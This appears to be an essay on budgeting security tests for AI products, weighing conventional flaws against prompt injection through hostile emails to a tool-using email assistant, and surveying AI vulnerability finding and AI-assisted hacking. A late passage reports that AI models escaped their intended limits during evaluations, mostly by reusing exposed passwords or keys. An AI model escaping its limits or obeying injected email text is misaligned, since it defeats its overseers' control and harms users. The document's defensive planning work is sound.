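Suppose each product's maker has 20 days for testing. All the values here are invented, and V is in thousands of dollars. For conventional flaws, V is 100, f is 0.8 and τ is 8 days. For model-level attacks, f is 0.4 and τ is 5 days, so testers find them faster but owners fix a smaller share. The two fix rates are close to those Cobalt reported for serious findings from API tests and AI tests.

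The products differ only in the model-level V. It is 20 for the chatbot, where the worst likely outcome is an embarrassing answer, and 150 for the email assistant. If the assistant gets t conventional days, the best split is where

10·e^(−t/8) = 12·e^(−(20 − t)/5)

The 10 is 100 × 0.8 ÷ 8, and the 12 is 150 × 0.4 ÷ 5. Taking logarithms gives t = (ln(10/12) + 20/5) ÷ (1/8 + 1/5), or 11.7 days.

| Product | Model-level V | Model-level f | Conventional days | Model-level days |
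|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on public documents | 20 | 0.4 | 18 | 2 |
| Email assistant | 150 | 0.4 | 12 | 8 |
| Email assistant whose maker fixes more | 150 | 0.8 | 10 | 10 |

Conventional testing gets more than half the days for the email assistant, even though the product's model-level V is higher. Owners fix twice as large a share of conventional flaws as of model-level ones, and conventional flaws take longer to find, so testers are still finding them in the later days.

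The exact split matters less than doing both kinds of testing. The email assistant's maker expects to lose $250,000. Dividing its 20 days of testing into 12 and 8 avoids about $110,000 of that loss, and an even split avoids $109,000. Spending all 20 days on conventional flaws avoids only $73,000.

Errors in the inputs also have a limited effect on the best split. Doubling the model-level V or f shifts about two days between the two kinds of testing, as the last row of the table shows. If undetected attacks made the true V ten times as large as the maker believed, about seven days would shift. Testers who are new to attacking models might need twice as long, with a τ of 10 days. They would avoid less loss ($95,000 instead of $110,000), but the best split would still be about 11 and 9 days.

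The budget also affects the split. The email assistant's maker has only eight days left after the report and retest, and the formula divides them about equally. The chatbot's maker should spend time on hostile prompts only if it has more than about 15 days, because below that another day of conventional testing is always worth more.

A maker can also use the formula to estimate how many days of testing to buy. At $2,000 a day, the email assistant's maker should stop at about 22 days, because another day would avoid less than $2,000 in losses. The chatbot's maker should stop at 13 days, all of conventional testing, because the two model-level days in the table would cost $4,000 and avoid about $2,600 in losses.

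### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the two kinds of loss as separate, but the loss from a chained attack such as the forwarded inbox falls under both. The maker should count that loss in only one of the two values of V. It should also have the testers check the tool code before they write hostile emails, so that they can aim the emails at whatever the code still allows.

Permissions also change V. Suppose attacks that need the send tool account for 100 of the assistant's V of 150. If the maker removes that tool, V falls to 50 and the best split becomes about 15 and 5 days. Removing the tool avoids $100,000 of losses, nearly as much as all 20 days of testing, and doesn't require a tester. The maker should therefore decide which tools the product needs before booking a test.

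If the maker has to keep the tool, an approval step that catches four out of five attacks that need the tool would lower V to 70 and make the split about 14 and 6.

The formula can undervalue model-level testing when the fix rate is low. If the maker can't fix any injections, f is zero and the formula gives model-level testing no days. But a finding that nobody can patch may still persuade the maker to remove a tool. Suppose a day of testing with hostile emails has a 50% chance of doing that. That day is worth $50,000 on average, while the most productive ordinary day in this example avoids about $11,000 in losses. Nearly all of the $50,000 comes from the first convincing demonstration.

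Expected loss also doesn't reflect how bad the worst case is. A 1% chance of losing $10 million and a certain loss of $100,000 both give a V of 100, but only the first could bankrupt a small company. Such a company should give more weight to whichever kind of attack could expose every customer's mailbox at once.

### How published scoping advice compares

Published advice mostly helps testers decide what to cover, not how long to spend on it. NVISO says the focus should depend on where a product falls between pure automation, which follows fixed rules, and pure AI. This agrees with the formula when more AI also means more ways to cause harm, as with the chatbot and the email assistant. NVISO also recommends using ordinary code to set limits and letting the model work within them.

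The amount of AI in a product can be a poor guide, though. A story-writing app may be nearly all AI, but if it reads nothing from strangers and has no tools, its model-level V is small. A refund system may be ordinary code except for one call to a model that decides whether a receipt is genuine, and that call could justify several days of testing.

Bozdemir wants companies to match testing to their maturity, starting with safety (whether the model produces harmful content), then adding security. This order could be a mistake for a new product that can already send mail, because the email assistant has the same permissions in its third year as on its first day, when its maker has probably had less time to fix conventional flaws. Maturity is more useful for estimating f and τ, since a team that has never dealt with an injection will probably fix fewer of them.

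Bozdemir also argues that people who test ordinary applications can apply their skills to AI products. If so, a company can have the same testers do both kinds of work, which also helps with chained attacks. Neither NVISO nor Bozdemir suggests how many days to spend on each kind.

7ASecurity's *LLM Pentesting Checklist* (2026) says a proper test should cover the model, its plug-ins and its data sources, and check for risks including prompt injection, data leakage and tool abuse. This is close to the four questions, because data sources show what strangers can write and plug-ins show what the agent can do. A company that buys such a test should still make sure somebody checks the login page and file ownership. In the worked example, conventional testing takes 12 of the email assistant's 20 days.

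Keeping AI tests separate from web tests, as Cobalt advises, can lock in the split before testing starts. With a shared pool of days for both, the testers can compare results halfway through and reassign the remaining time. If four days of hostile emails have produced nothing, while every second request to the file server reveals a new flaw, the testers should move to the file server, whatever the original plan was.

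### AI that finds conventional flaws

The invented τ of eight days is based on people looking for conventional flaws by hand, but AI now does much of this work. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

AI models also find flaws in software that experts have already examined closely. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity, nearly a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it fixed in all of 2025.

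In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in roughly the first month. According to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*, one partner, the internet company Cloudflare, found about 2,000 bugs in its own critical systems, 400 of them high or critical, with fewer false alarms than human testers.

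People still have to check the results. By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in its own scans of open-source projects but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. If the email assistant's maker gets 60 possible flaws from an overnight scan and each takes half an hour to check, a tester needs nearly four working days for all of them. AI can therefore shorten τ a good deal, but not to near zero.

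Fixing flaws is slower still. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes Anthropic's totals for 22 May, when 1,596 flaws had been reported to 281 open-source projects and 97 had been patched. The security company VulnCheck, which has followed the project critically, found a larger gap in November. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic's public ledger marks 217 as fixed.

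Dividing those two numbers gives 0.6%, which greatly understates the fix rate. The total seems to consist of what Anthropic (2026) calls candidates, meaning every distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. Developers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. The number of fixes is also uncertain. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 fixes in the ledger in September, when Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco may have fixed many flaws in their own products without adding to either count.

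The quality of the findings is also disputed. According to VulnCheck, Anthropic reports that 94.2% of its findings are true positives, but the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 reports did not describe vulnerabilities. We can't judge the accuracy of the other findings from one project. Anthropic calls true positives only one proxy for impact and considers patches a more reliable one, though they take a long time to appear.

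The maker of the email assistant is in a better position than an open-source volunteer, because it employs the people who wrote the code. But its developers could also fall behind if a scan produces hundreds of findings just before a launch. If the conventional fix rate in the example dropped from 0.8 to 0.4, the best split would move from 12 and 8 to about 10 and 10. Before paying for more scans, the maker should check that its developers have time to deal with the results.

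Most of these results come from browsers, libraries and other widely used code, so they are weak evidence about flaws such as a missing ownership check in a private web application. An exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is somewhat more relevant. AISI used AI models to look for mistakes in its own cloud settings and found some, but the methods that took more human effort gave more conclusive results.

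### Attackers with the same tools

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) provides the clearest evidence of how little human effort a conventional attack can take. It describes a simulated company network with stronger defences than an earlier test network and no deliberate way in. The two OpenAI models in the title broke into the network in every run they completed, without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

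GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). At $2,000 per tester-day, $168 pays for about 40 minutes of a tester's time.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it did not give them any passwords. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems.

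Most of these limits matter less to a tester than to a criminal. A company can give its own testers internal access and tell its security team not to interfere. The safeguards are the main obstacle, since OpenAI reserves the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 for approved security users.

Results on real products are less one-sided. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of easy challenges on real software and hardware, 30% of medium ones, 39% of hard ones, and none in the top "elite" group. The difficulty labels are probably imprecise, since it did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Its gain over GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved between 14% and 17% in the easy, medium and hard groups, is clearer than the differences between those groups.

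Criminals can't easily get the strongest models without safeguards, but they may not have to wait long for comparable ones. AISI found that models anyone can download were four to seven months behind the best models on hacking tasks. That estimate predates the most recent gains in ability, so the gap could be wider now.

Attackers are already using weaker tools. In early November, the UK's NCSC warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents, although experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency reported that attacks using AI had risen markedly since September. It said the attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

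These attacks exploit familiar weaknesses. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's view that the tools give a typical attacker no new abilities, but search more thoroughly, work faster and cost little to run. In minutes, they can find a forgotten key or an unprotected API that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The agency thinks basic security practices would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. It also says the tools are currently noisy and easy to detect, which helps only companies that monitor for attacks.

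In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta escaped their intended limits and reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

In the formula, AI therefore lowers the conventional τ for testers and raises the conventional V, because a flaw that used to require a skilled attacker now has many more people who could exploit it. The two effects push the split in opposite directions. These are the results for the email assistant with 20 days, if AI cuts the conventional τ from eight days to two:

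| Conventional V | Conventional days | Model-level days |
|---|---|---|
| 100, as before | 7 | 13 |
| 200 | 8 | 12 |
| 400 | 9 | 11 |

Even if the expected loss from conventional flaws quadruples, the maker should spend fewer days on them than the original 12. Those flaws are still as important, and the maker should still look for them first, since an AI scan costs little and attackers can run one too. A person can then spend more time on hostile emails. The maker can also buy fewer days. At $2,000 a day, 13 conventional days were worth buying before, but with the shorter τ only six are, or seven if the expected loss doubles.

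This shift towards model-level testing depends on AI speeding up conventional testing more than it speeds up attacks on models. Automated attackers such as OpenAI's and Gray Swan's can already write and try hostile text. If AI made both kinds of testing four times as fast, the maker could get the results of the original 20 days in five, with three days of conventional testing and two of model-level testing, the same proportions as before.
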